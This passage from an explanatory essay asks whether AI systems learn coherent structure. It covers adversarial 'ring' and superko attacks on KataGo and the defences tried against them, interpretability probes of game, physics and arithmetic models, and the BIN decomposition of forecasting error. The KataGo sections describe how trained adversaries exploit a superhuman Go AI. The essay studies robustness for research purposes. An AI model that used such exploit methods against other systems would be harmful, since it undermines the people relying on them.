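In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its practice games to start from positions with such rings. This worked against the existing adversary, which won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move.

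Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, retested this defence on networks that had received more than twice as much of the training. An updated ring attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 network when the network searched 65,536 positions per move.

The researchers also found an attack without rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and can't take back the stone that captured them, because Go's superko rule forbids repeating an earlier board position. This attack won 91% of games against a December 2023 network searching 512 positions per move, which the researchers consider superhuman at 64. KataGo's network receives a marker for every move that superko forbids, but the rule barely affects its predictions in these positions. The attack works much like a held-out test that changes a rule, except that this rule had always been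 in force and had rarely mattered.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, which was its opponent in 18% of the practice games, and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo learned to beat every adversary it had trained against, but the adversary from the last round won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. That adversary took about a quarter as much computing power to train as the KataGo it was attacking.

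An adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds used less than 5% of KataGo's compute and won 81% of games at 512 positions per move. At 4,096 positions it won only 4%, so the defence did make some attacks harder.

The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, so it could plausibly have trouble with a ring that spans half the board. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. By their estimate, it reached the level of the top human players when searching 32,768 positions per move. An adversary adapted to it won 78% of games when the transformer searched twice as many positions. The original adversary, which had not been trained against this type of network, won 2.5% of games when the transformer searched 512 positions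 per move.

With the type of network ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues suspected self-play. A program that only plays against itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistakes.

### What has happened since

In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, compared a purely convolutional network with one that mixed the two types, training both on a million games between strong human players. On 24 games from the original attack, the attack had a 70% probability of succeeding against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. The mixed network also read ladders, which are long zigzag chases across the board, more accurately (80% against 59%).

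This is a real improvement, but those 24 games came from an adversary trained against KataGo. Tseng and colleagues had already found that defending against a fixed attack is easy and that the difficulty lies in withstanding one trained against the new defence. The convolutional network had learned from human games, which, like self-play games, contain few rings. It was still easy to attack, so self-play can't be the whole explanation.

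KataGo's creator, David Wu, says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that hand-made training examples have corrected the vast majority of the positions KataGo used to misjudge. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved. The rings of stones in these positions can vary in size, in the groups inside and outside them, and in how many empty points each group has left, so some combination will always be missing from the examples.

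KataGo has continued to improve. Its training site lists a new, very strong network from April 2026, and *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, describes a later design based on transformers. Nobody seems to have published a test of freshly trained adversaries against these networks, so the win rates above describe KataGo as it was between 2022 and 2024. A transformer alone did not remove the weakness in 2024, so the change of design offers little reassurance.

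A July 2026 match is a better guide to KataGo's ordinary strength. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). He had a two-stone head start and five hours of thinking time in the deciding game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credits his win to avoiding fights and securing territory, a very different strategy from the ring attack. If the best human player needs two extra stones for a close match, KataGo's skill in normal games is hard to dismiss as an artefact.

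### Missing structure or a gap in real skill?

People who see this weakness as only a gap in KataGo's skill can point out that these positions are rare. Suppose one normal game in 10,000 contains a ring of stones that KataGo misjudges, and that it always loses that game. KataGo would then lose 0.01% of its games this way, and a random sample of 1,000 games would contain no such game about 90% of the time. It would be odd to conclude from such a rare weakness that KataGo has not learned Go.

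The search for the weakness was also one-sided. The adversary trained for the equivalent of more than 2,200 days on a single graphics processor, against a copy of KataGo that could not learn from its losses. Nobody can stop a human champion from learning while an opponent trains against them, so we don't know what such a search would find. People do have related weaknesses. A group in Go is safe if it surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once. As a rule of thumb, an eye is false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. Wu notes that this rule fails for a group that forms a loop, and that beginners find this confusing too.

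But beginners understand the exception soon after someone explains it, whereas KataGo's networks still lost to new variants after training on many examples. Tseng and colleagues judged the variants about equally easy for a human to defend against. In terms of the excess drop, a human's score would hardly change between variants, while a network that had learned to beat one attack could lose most of its games to another. If KataGo had learned a rule for when a ring is safe, that rule should have covered both attacks.

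The blog post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, written before Tseng and colleagues ran their experiments, set out two possibilities. KataGo might have almost the right concepts, with one or two bugs that further training could remove, or it might have so many errors that a new adversary could always find another. The later evidence mostly supports the second possibility, since new attacks beat every defence that Tseng and colleagues tried. But some of those attacks needed more computing power or won less often, so the errors may eventually run out.

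Most plausibly, KataGo has learned a lot of real structure but judges whether a group is safe by an approximation that works for ordinary groups and fails for rings. How much this matters depends on the claim under audit. The failure refutes the claim that KataGo has a general grasp of which groups are safe, but it hardly affects the claim that KataGo outplays people in normal games. It would be a serious problem for anyone relying on KataGo against an opponent who can choose the positions.

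### Why failure does not point to averaging

A system can fail on new cases for many reasons, so a large excess drop does not prove that the original score was aggregated noise. The system may instead have memorised the old answers, misread the new format or learned a rule that holds only for the old cases, none of which involves scattered errors that cancel.

Suppose a system votes over several runs and its score falls from 90% on the original test to 78% on new cases. The auditor reruns both tests and finds single-run accuracies of 84% and 72%. Voting added six points each time, so the whole drop came from lower single-run accuracy. Voting also explains just six points of the original 90%, which the auditor could have found from the original test alone. For averaging during training, a temperature sweep would be more informative than new cases.

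KataGo's failure looks like mostly bias, in the previous section's terms, because the program misjudges one ring after another in much the same way. By default, KataGo averages its network's suggested moves over rotated and mirrored copies of the board, which should cancel errors that depend on orientation. This mistake survives the averaging because a ring remains a ring in every copy. With more search, the adversary still won 72% of games, down from 100%.

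Passing a held-out test doesn't rule out averaging either, because an ensemble will keep its lead wherever its members' errors still scatter.

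## The case for examining internal structure

KataGo's losses show that it misjudges rings of stones, but not which faulty rule it uses to judge them. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks would like to find that rule directly. They argue that two systems can give the same answers on a test even though one applies a general rule and the other a patchwork of local ones. The systems' answers differ only on cases the patchwork doesn't cover, and the test may not include any.

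*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) describes two versions of a small network that can't be told apart by their output because they draw the same picture. The network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, and its outputs together form a symmetrical skull. One version represents the symmetry itself. The other, which conventional training usually produces, has two unrelated pathways for the two sides of the face.

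### Learning from a few examples

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, look for such differences without examining the network's internals. Their inductive bias probe tests how a model generalises from a small amount of new data. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some rules over others when several fit the data. A model that has learned the structure of a domain should favour rules consistent with that structure.

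They tried the probe on the board game Othello, with models that had learned to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves. It works as follows:

1. Give every board position a random label, 0 or 1. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, and these all get the same label.
2. Fine-tune the model, meaning train it briefly on new data, with 100 labelled examples.
3. Have the fine-tuned model label move lists it has not yet seen.
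4. Repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, starting from the original model each time.
5. Check how often two move lists get the same label when they lead to the same board, and how often they get different labels when they lead to different boards.

Since the labels are random, unseen boards have no correct answer, and the probe measures only whether the answers depend on the board. On both checks, perfect performance scores 1 and an uninformative model scores 0. A model that gives everything the label 0 would pass the first check but fail the second.

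A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, chose legal moves 99.9% of the time but scored only 0.70 and 0.62 on the two checks. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made the model rely more on the board. The trained model was more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same next moves. It seems to have learned about as much of the board as it needed to predict legal moves.

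But when the researchers fine-tuned the trained and untrained transformers to tell which player had more pieces, the trained one reached 95.6% accuracy and the untrained one 75.4%. The trained transformer must already have learned something useful about the board, so a low score on the probe doesn't show that a model has no relevant structure.

### Accurate orbits and meaningless forces

The best-known use of the probe concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of planetary positions. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

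F = G · m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A model that had learned this law should need few examples to predict forces.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on forces from our own solar system, with 1% of the true values as training data, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To find out which law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits the data. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all nonsensical. One of them was

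F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)),

which does not even include the distance to the sun.

The task was feasible. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities predicted the forces well, and symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned piecemeal rules instead of a single law.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

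*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the model started training with no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues examined the published model with a linear probe, a weighted sum of a network's internal values fitted to a known quantity. The probe recovered the planets' coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a model with such imprecise coordinates can hardly work out distances, let alone forces.

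They therefore trained new transformers on ordinary numbers instead of bins. They also added noise to the past positions during training, so that the models learned to cope with their own small errors. Finally, they varied the context length, which is the number of past positions a model can use. Under Newton's laws, two positions are enough for a short time step:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

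The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and gravity supplies the acceleration. The table gives the R² of linear probes for the forces and for the shape of the orbit.

| Context length | Forces | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

When the transformer was given two of the planet's positions as context, it represented forces, as Newton did. When it was given a hundred, it fitted an ellipse to the planet's path and continued the curve, which is how Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. The model with the longer context made more accurate predictions.

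The Newtonian result is less impressive than it looks. Every sun in this experiment had the same mass, whereas in the earlier one the mass varied by a factor of ten. Two positions reveal a planet's place and speed but not the mass of its sun, so a model given only two positions could not have predicted the earlier data well. The formula above also makes the acceleration easy to calculate from three successive positions. A probe may therefore find the force in almost any model that accurately predicts the next position from the last two.

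Whether fitting ellipses counts as coherent structure depends on the claim under audit. For a claim about planets orbiting one star, it meets the definition of coherent specialisation, because the model applies a single rule in the same way to every orbit. That rule would fail for a spacecraft that fires its engine or a planet with two suns, while the force law would still apply. Liu and colleagues call fitting ellipses a form of curve-fitting, and expect only a model of the underlying mechanism to cope with situations unlike its training data.

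The ellipse also shows that a result can depend on both averaging and structure. Fitting an ellipse to a hundred noisy positions of a planet cancels much of their noise, but the result is useful only because planets move in ellipses.

### When the test changes the model

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, raise a different objection, that fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the planetary experiment and applied a linear probe to the unmodified model. The probe recovered the inverse-square pattern of gravity in unfamiliar solar systems, with a correlation above 0.90. After fine-tuning, the correlation was about 0.05.

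They found that fine-tuning had made the network discard quantities that change during an orbit, such as speed and distance, and rely on constants such as mass. This fits the strange formulas that Vafa and colleagues obtained, three of which contain a mass but no distance.

Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. In a supernova simulation, the original networks failed to learn the dynamics, but a fully fine-tuned network predicted the energy fairly accurately. It had evidently learned to do this from the test's own training data.

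Linear probes have the opposite weakness. Vafa and colleagues point out that many different descriptions of a domain may be readable from a network, and a probe can't show which of them the network uses. To find out, an auditor has to change the internal values and see whether the answers change as expected.

Any of these methods can find patterns even in a network that has learned nothing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, and even experiments that alter a network, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics detected responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. An auditor should therefore run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network and trust only what it finds in the trained network beyond that baseline.

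### Concepts that grandmasters could learn

The most direct evidence of structure in a superhuman system comes from AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that human players might not have, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

AlphaZero compares many possible lines of play before choosing a move. The researchers assumed that it prefers one line to another because the better line has more (or sometimes less) of some concept. In the simplest case, they searched for a list of weights v such that

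v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ stands for the network's internal values along the chosen line and z⁻ for those along a rejected line. Of all the lists that satisfy this, they took the one with the smallest total weight, which leaves out most irrelevant values. They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, because these were likely to involve something difficult.

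Two filters removed most of the candidates. The first tested whether another network could learn each concept. An earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating the concept was trained on some of those positions and tested on the others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second removed 27.1% of the rest, keeping a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from human games did.

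Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, though the numbers are small. The percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after, and the fourth grandmaster solved just one more puzzle. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions.

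Even so, aggregated noise would not easily explain these results. The grandmasters saw only four examples of each concept and then found AlphaZero's move in positions they had not seen, so the examples must have had something in common that a person could learn. When the researchers strengthened the network's internal patterns for known chess themes, it solved more puzzles on those themes, so at least some of these patterns affect its moves.

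The study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's strength comes from such concepts. The filters select for general, teachable ideas, so a program that was mostly patchwork could still produce a few. The rejected candidates aren't evidence of patchwork either, because the student network may already have learned some of them.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that language models do simple arithmetic using a patchwork of methods. They mainly studied Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The model had to answer immediately, without working in steps.

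To find the parts that matter, they used activation patching. They ran the model on one sum, replaced one component's internal values with those from a different sum, and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. The components with large effects accounted for 96% of the model's performance. In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough.

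Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of every number in that range. Others respond when a number is even or leaves a particular remainder. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to such rules. They call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", and consider it neither memorisation nor a proper algorithm.

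Suppose three rules apply to 226 − 68. The first supports numbers from 150 to 180, the second supports numbers ending in 8, and the third supports numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Each rule alone supports many wrong answers, but the first two together leave only 158, 168 and 178, and adding the third leaves only 158, the correct answer.

To test whether the model relies on such rules, the researchers switched off all the neurons that followed one rule, then gave the model sums to which that rule applied. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other sums. It did not drop to zero, partly because other rules still supported the right answer. When the model made mistakes, it had at least as many relevant rules, but they gave the right answer slightly less support.

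When a model does arithmetic by combining separate rules, the process resembles a vote inside a single run, which an auditor could not detect by comparing one run with many. It is not quite aggregated noise, since each rule contains some real knowledge of arithmetic. But it falls short of coherent specialisation because, unlike the method taught in schools, the rules are not guaranteed to single out the right answer to every sum.

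Later work suggests the patchwork is more orderly. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. The most important neurons overlapped across the three formats and mostly followed the same kinds of rules in each. When a model solved a calculation in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' values from the successful run to the failed one corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction.

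The shared rules are evidence of coherence, because the model applies them the same way to differently worded versions of a problem. The repairs are weaker evidence. The researchers copied values from the later layers, where the successful run had already computed the answer, so the repairs may only have transferred that answer.

It is also hard to rule out that a model uses an exact method alongside heuristics. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found that heuristics explain how models compare measurements, but notes that its methods cannot exclude exact computation and that a model may use both.

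### What these methods can do now

An auditor can't yet expect a full explanation of how a leading AI system reaches its answers. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully understand how neural networks work, but it now focuses more on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so the team needs tools that directly inspect the values these models compute internally. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind, away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

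Some researchers are more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If it is correct, it would help auditors a great deal, but understanding the neurons is only part of the task. Nikankin and colleagues could label nearly all the neurons important for simple sums, yet researchers still disagree about whether the model might also compute answers exactly.

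Auditors may be able to answer more limited questions, such as whether a model combined two facts or recalled a familiar answer. The Jacobian lens, a tool from Anthropic, lists the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. When a model names the language spoken in an author's country of birth, an auditor could check whether the country appears before the language. If it does, the model probably combined two facts. The tool averages measurements from many places in a text, and some are very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that mostly discards the noisy ones and finds intermediate steps more reliably, though they present it as preliminary work.

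The methods also differ in how much access they need:

| Method | What it can show | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in a prompt | How the model generalises from a few cases | Ordinary use |
| Inductive bias probe | Whether new learning follows a proposed structure | Fine-tuning the model many times |
| Linear probe | Whether a quantity is present inside the model | Reading internal values |
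| Activation patching | Whether the model uses a component | Reading and changing internal values |
| Concept extraction, as with AlphaZero | Whether the model's plans share a teachable idea | Internal values, search records and earlier versions |
| Changing the context length | Which structure a design tends to learn | Training new models |

Most of these methods also require the auditor to guess the structure in advance. An auditor who tested the long-context planetary model only for forces would have missed the ellipses.

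An outsider auditing a closed commercial model can usually do only what the first row describes. Vafa and colleagues tried this on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the others. Most of the predictions were poor. However, the prompt didn't label the numbers as forces, so the models may have known Newton's law without recognising that it applied. An auditor could test this by repeating the experiment with the labels added.

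## Does the gain come from more information or less noise?

An auditor who can't look inside a system can still compare its forecasts with what happened. If its forecasts are more accurate than the experts', the system may have used more information than they did, or it may have used much the same information less erratically. The same question arises when one person forecasts better than another, and researchers have years of data on human forecasters.

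Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) proposed the BIN model in *Bias, Information, Noise* to separate information from noise. They explain it with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. Someone who knows nothing about the tosses should always say 0.25. A forecaster who has seen the first toss should say 0 after tails and 0.5 after heads. These forecasts have a variance of 0.0625. Their covariance with the outcome, which measures how far the two move together, is also 0.0625. Because these figures are equal, all the variation in the forecasts tracks the outcome and counts as information.

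Noise arises when a forecaster reacts to something irrelevant. Suppose the researcher reports the first toss and an unrelated one, and the forecaster mistakes them for the two tosses in the game. The forecast is 1 after two heads and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 0.1875 but its covariance with the outcome is still 0.0625, so the forecaster has information of 0.0625 and noise of 0.1875 − 0.0625 = 0.125.

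Bias is a shift in the average forecast. A forecaster who saw the first toss but believed the coin lands heads 60% of the time would forecast 0 or 0.6, which averages 0.3 instead of 0.25.

With these definitions, the expected Brier score is

Brier score = variance of the outcome + bias² − information + noise.

The variance of the outcome here is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

| What the forecaster goes by | Forecasts | Information | Noise | Brier score |
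|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| The first toss | 0 or 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.125 |
| The first toss and an unrelated one | 0 or 1 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

The noisy forecaster knows something useful and still does worse than someone who knows nothing.

### From coins to real events

For real events, Satopää and colleagues assume a hidden variable Z*, the sum of everything past and future that bears on the event. The event happens if Z* is above zero. Each forecaster has a reading of the evidence, Z, which may miss relevant signals and include irrelevant ones. Both variables follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and Z* has a variance of 1. Then

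bias = average of Z − average of Z*

information = covariance of Z and Z*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

forecast = Φ(Z / √(1 − information)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Information runs from 0 to 1, which would be omniscience, and noise has no upper limit. A reading of 0.5 becomes a forecast of 73% for a forecaster with information of 0.32, and 79% for one with 0.60, because the better-informed forecaster has less reason to expect surprises.

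In the BIN model, "bias" means that forecasts are too high or too low on average over many questions. This is narrower than its meaning in the split of error across repeated runs. Suppose a model gives one event a 90% chance in every run and it doesn't happen, and gives another a 10% chance in every run and it does. The earlier method would classify all of this error as bias, because the runs never differ. In the BIN model, the two errors count as noise because they are in opposite directions, even though running the model again would not remove them.

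### What made superforecasters better

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as Serbia becoming a candidate for EU membership. The project gave some a tutorial in probabilistic reasoning and put some in teams, where they could debate each other's forecasts. It named the top 2% each year "superforecasters" and let them work together the following year.

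The table compares forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled. The last three columns give the share of the first group's expected Brier score that each component removed.

| Comparison | Brier scores | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals: untrained and trained | 0.21, 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Teams: untrained and trained | 0.18, 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
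| Untrained: individuals and teams | 0.22, 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Trained: individuals and teams | 0.19, 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 0.14, 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 0.19, 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

Noise reduction is the largest component in every row. It accounts for nearly all the benefit of the tutorial, even though the project designed it to reduce biases such as neglecting base rates. Noise reduction also accounts for half of the superforecasters' advantage over untrained individuals, while information accounts for about a sixth. Satopää and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters' success comes more from discipline than from unusually clever readings of the news.

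That conclusion needs some care because the three components interact. Removing noise helps more when a forecaster has information that the noise obscures. The researchers therefore change the components one at a time, in all six possible orders, and average the results. In their example, one group answers 0 or 1 at random, for a Brier score of 0.5, and another is omniscient. Giving the first group full information changes nothing while the noise remains, and removing the noise afterwards lowers the score by the full 0.5. If the noise is removed first, the forecasts settle at 50%, which lowers the score by 0.25, and adding information lowers it by the other 0.25. Averaging the two orders attributes three-quarters of the improvement to noise reduction. This is a sensible way to divide credit, but removing noise without adding information would have achieved only half of the improvement.

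The model estimates that about 20% of the questions in the last row ended in a change from the status quo. A forecaster who said 20% every time would have had no noise, no bias and no information, and would have scored 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. That beats the untrained individuals' 0.19, although nobody knew the rate in advance. Getting from 0.16 to the superforecasters' 0.08 required information. The model estimates the superforecasters' information at 0.60, nearly twice the untrained individuals' 0.32, and their noise at 0.28, compared with 1.02 for the untrained individuals.

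The project also chose superforecasters by their scores rather than assigning people at random. Satopää and colleagues point out that a very noisy forecaster could hardly have qualified. The comparison therefore describes what good forecasters are like but doesn't explain how they became good.

### What different ways of pooling add

In a later paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, the same team (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) found that simple averaging of forecasts helps almost entirely by reducing noise. When they averaged the probabilities of untrained individuals 30 days ahead, lower noise improved the Brier score by about 0.07, while more bias and less information worsened it by about 0.02.

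The bias arises because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. A forecast near 0 can be much too high but only slightly too low, so errors move the average towards 50%. One remedy is the probit average, which converts each probability to the unbounded scale of Z, averages the results, and converts back. For forecasts of 50% and 99%, the ordinary average is 74.5% and the probit average is 88%. In the tournament data, the probit average improved accuracy by reducing noise and left bias and information almost unchanged.

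The loss of information is easier to see with the coins. Two forecasters estimate the probability that both tosses land heads, but one sees only the first toss and the other only the second. After two heads, each says 0.5, and so does their average, although together they have enough evidence to be certain. After one head and one tail, they say 0.5 and 0, which average to 0.25, although the right answer is 0. Averaging still improves the expected Brier score from 0.125 to 0.094, but someone who combined what they had seen would score 0.

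Two other methods recovered some of this lost information. A Bayesian aggregator estimates how much of the disagreement could be noise and treats the rest as a sign of different evidence. About half its gain came from noise reduction, and the other half came from less bias and more information. Prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome and the price serves as the forecast, extracted the most information and gave the largest overall gain of the methods that need no record of past performance. The market results come from only two markets in one year of the tournament.

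For superforecasters, the more complicated methods had no significant advantage over averaging. This is probably because they already shared most of the available evidence, so their remaining disagreements were mostly noise.

An auditor needs to know whether an ensemble's higher score comes from more information or less noise. Averaging ten runs of one model on the same prompt can do little except reduce noise, because every run has the same evidence. If ten models each search for their own news, they may hold different evidence, and combining it well adds information that no single model had. An auditor can test for this by giving every member the same documents and measuring how much of the ensemble's advantage remains.

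### Five rewards for one language model

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (August 2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues applied the BIN model to language models. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire by a given date. The model received summaries of articles published before a cutoff, reasoned about them and gave a probability. Its reward depended on what then happened.

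The experiment varied only the reward formula. All five formulas are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true probability, but they penalise errors differently. If an event happens, the logarithmic rule penalises a forecast of 1% twice as much as a forecast of 10% (4.6 against 2.3), while the Brier rule penalises it only about a fifth more (0.98 against 0.81). The spherical rule changes about as smoothly as the Brier rule. One of the two "beta" rules gives more weight to errors among low probabilities, and the other gives more weight to errors near 50%.

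Turtel and colleagues tested each version on 965 held-out questions and collected five separate answers to each. The Brier scores below are averages over single answers, and the components are percentages of the untrained model's expected Brier score. A negative figure means training made that component worse.

| Reward | Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
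| None | 0.186 | | | |
| Brier | 0.165 | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Beta, low probabilities | 0.168 | 6.6% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 6.4% | 2.2% | −0.4% |
| Beta, near 50% | 0.173 | 3.7% | 3.7% | −1.6% |

The model trained with the Brier reward gained more information, while the one trained with the logarithmic reward became less noisy. Their total scores were nearly the same, so the totals alone would not reveal this difference.

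This difference persisted when the researchers trained each version three times. The small difference in Brier score did not, and the logarithmic reward did slightly better on average. The two versions were equally good at ranking events that happened above events that didn't, so the extra information and the extra noise seem to have roughly cancelled out.

Unlike the human forecasters, the language model improved mostly by reducing bias. The trained versions gave low probabilities much more often than the original, which suggests that the original had overestimated how often things happen. Correcting this bias is useful, but it takes little understanding of any particular event.

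Some of the improvement did not require training. Taking the median of five answers from the untrained model lowered its Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179, about a third of the reduction that training with the Brier reward achieved in single answers. After that training, taking the median lowered the score by only another 0.004. An auditor who compared a trained model's median with an untrained model's single answers would credit training with some of the improvement that came from taking the median.

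Three of the five researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, a company that trains forecasting models and markets them under the name Foresight. The other two are Satopää and Philip Tetlock, who helped develop the BIN model. The company built the questions with its proprietary software, which makes the experiment harder for outsiders to repeat. It has more commercial interest in showing that such training works than in which reward wins, so that interest bears less on the comparison between rewards. The study is also limited to one model and one set of questions, and three of the five rewards had only a single training run.

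### What counts as noise

Auditors can't apply the BIN model to most of the systems they might want to examine. It needs probabilities for yes-or-no events whose outcomes are known, so it doesn't suit chess moves or written diagnoses. It also needs many questions. The tournament comparisons used between 87 and 191 questions, and even with 140, the plausible range for the superforecasters' noise was 0.15 to 0.48.

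Satopää and colleagues tested their assumptions on simulated data and found that moderate departures from a normal distribution, or moderate links between questions, did little harm. But putting the published estimates into the model's formula gives expected Brier scores of about 0.24 for untrained individuals and 0.13 for superforecasters, while the actual scores were 0.19 and 0.08. The model gets the difference between the groups about right, but its scores for both are about 0.05 too high. Its percentages are therefore better read as a rough ordering than as measurements.

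A deeper problem is that noise includes any variation in the forecasts that doesn't track the outcome, whether or not it is random. Suppose a forecaster always overestimates the chance of change in Asia and underestimates it in Europe. Over a mixed set of questions, these two stable biases cancel in the average and appear as noise. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that their noise term could include systematic effects that the model leaves out. They also deliberately count overconfidence as noise, since random errors in reading the evidence make forecasts too extreme.

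As a result, a forecaster can appear less noisy by becoming more cautious. Suppose the forecaster in the coin game who hears about one real toss and one unrelated toss now knows that one of them is irrelevant, but not which. The right forecast is then 0.5 after two heads, 0.25 after one head and 0 after none. The forecaster hears the same tosses as before, but the Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.156. By the definitions above, noise falls from 0.125 to zero and information halves to 0.031.

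To get round this, the BIN model assumes that forecasters don't know about their own noise and so don't correct for it. That is plausible for untrained volunteers but more doubtful for a language model trained on a scoring rule, because training rewards that correction. Part of any improvement that the method attributes to less noise may therefore come from the language model making its forecasts less extreme overall.

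An auditor can check by adjusting the original model's forecasts with a simple formula, fitted on separate questions, that moves them all up or down and closer together or further apart. If the adjusted forecasts match the trained model's, training has taught it little about individual events. The auditor can also compare how well the two models rank events, since the formula doesn't change the order of the forecasts. When one event happened and another didn't, the original GPT-OSS-120B gave the higher probability to the one that happened in 72.5% of pairs, and the Brier-trained version did so in 75.1%. Training therefore did a little more than make the forecasts less extreme.

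### When the experts' advantage is steadiness

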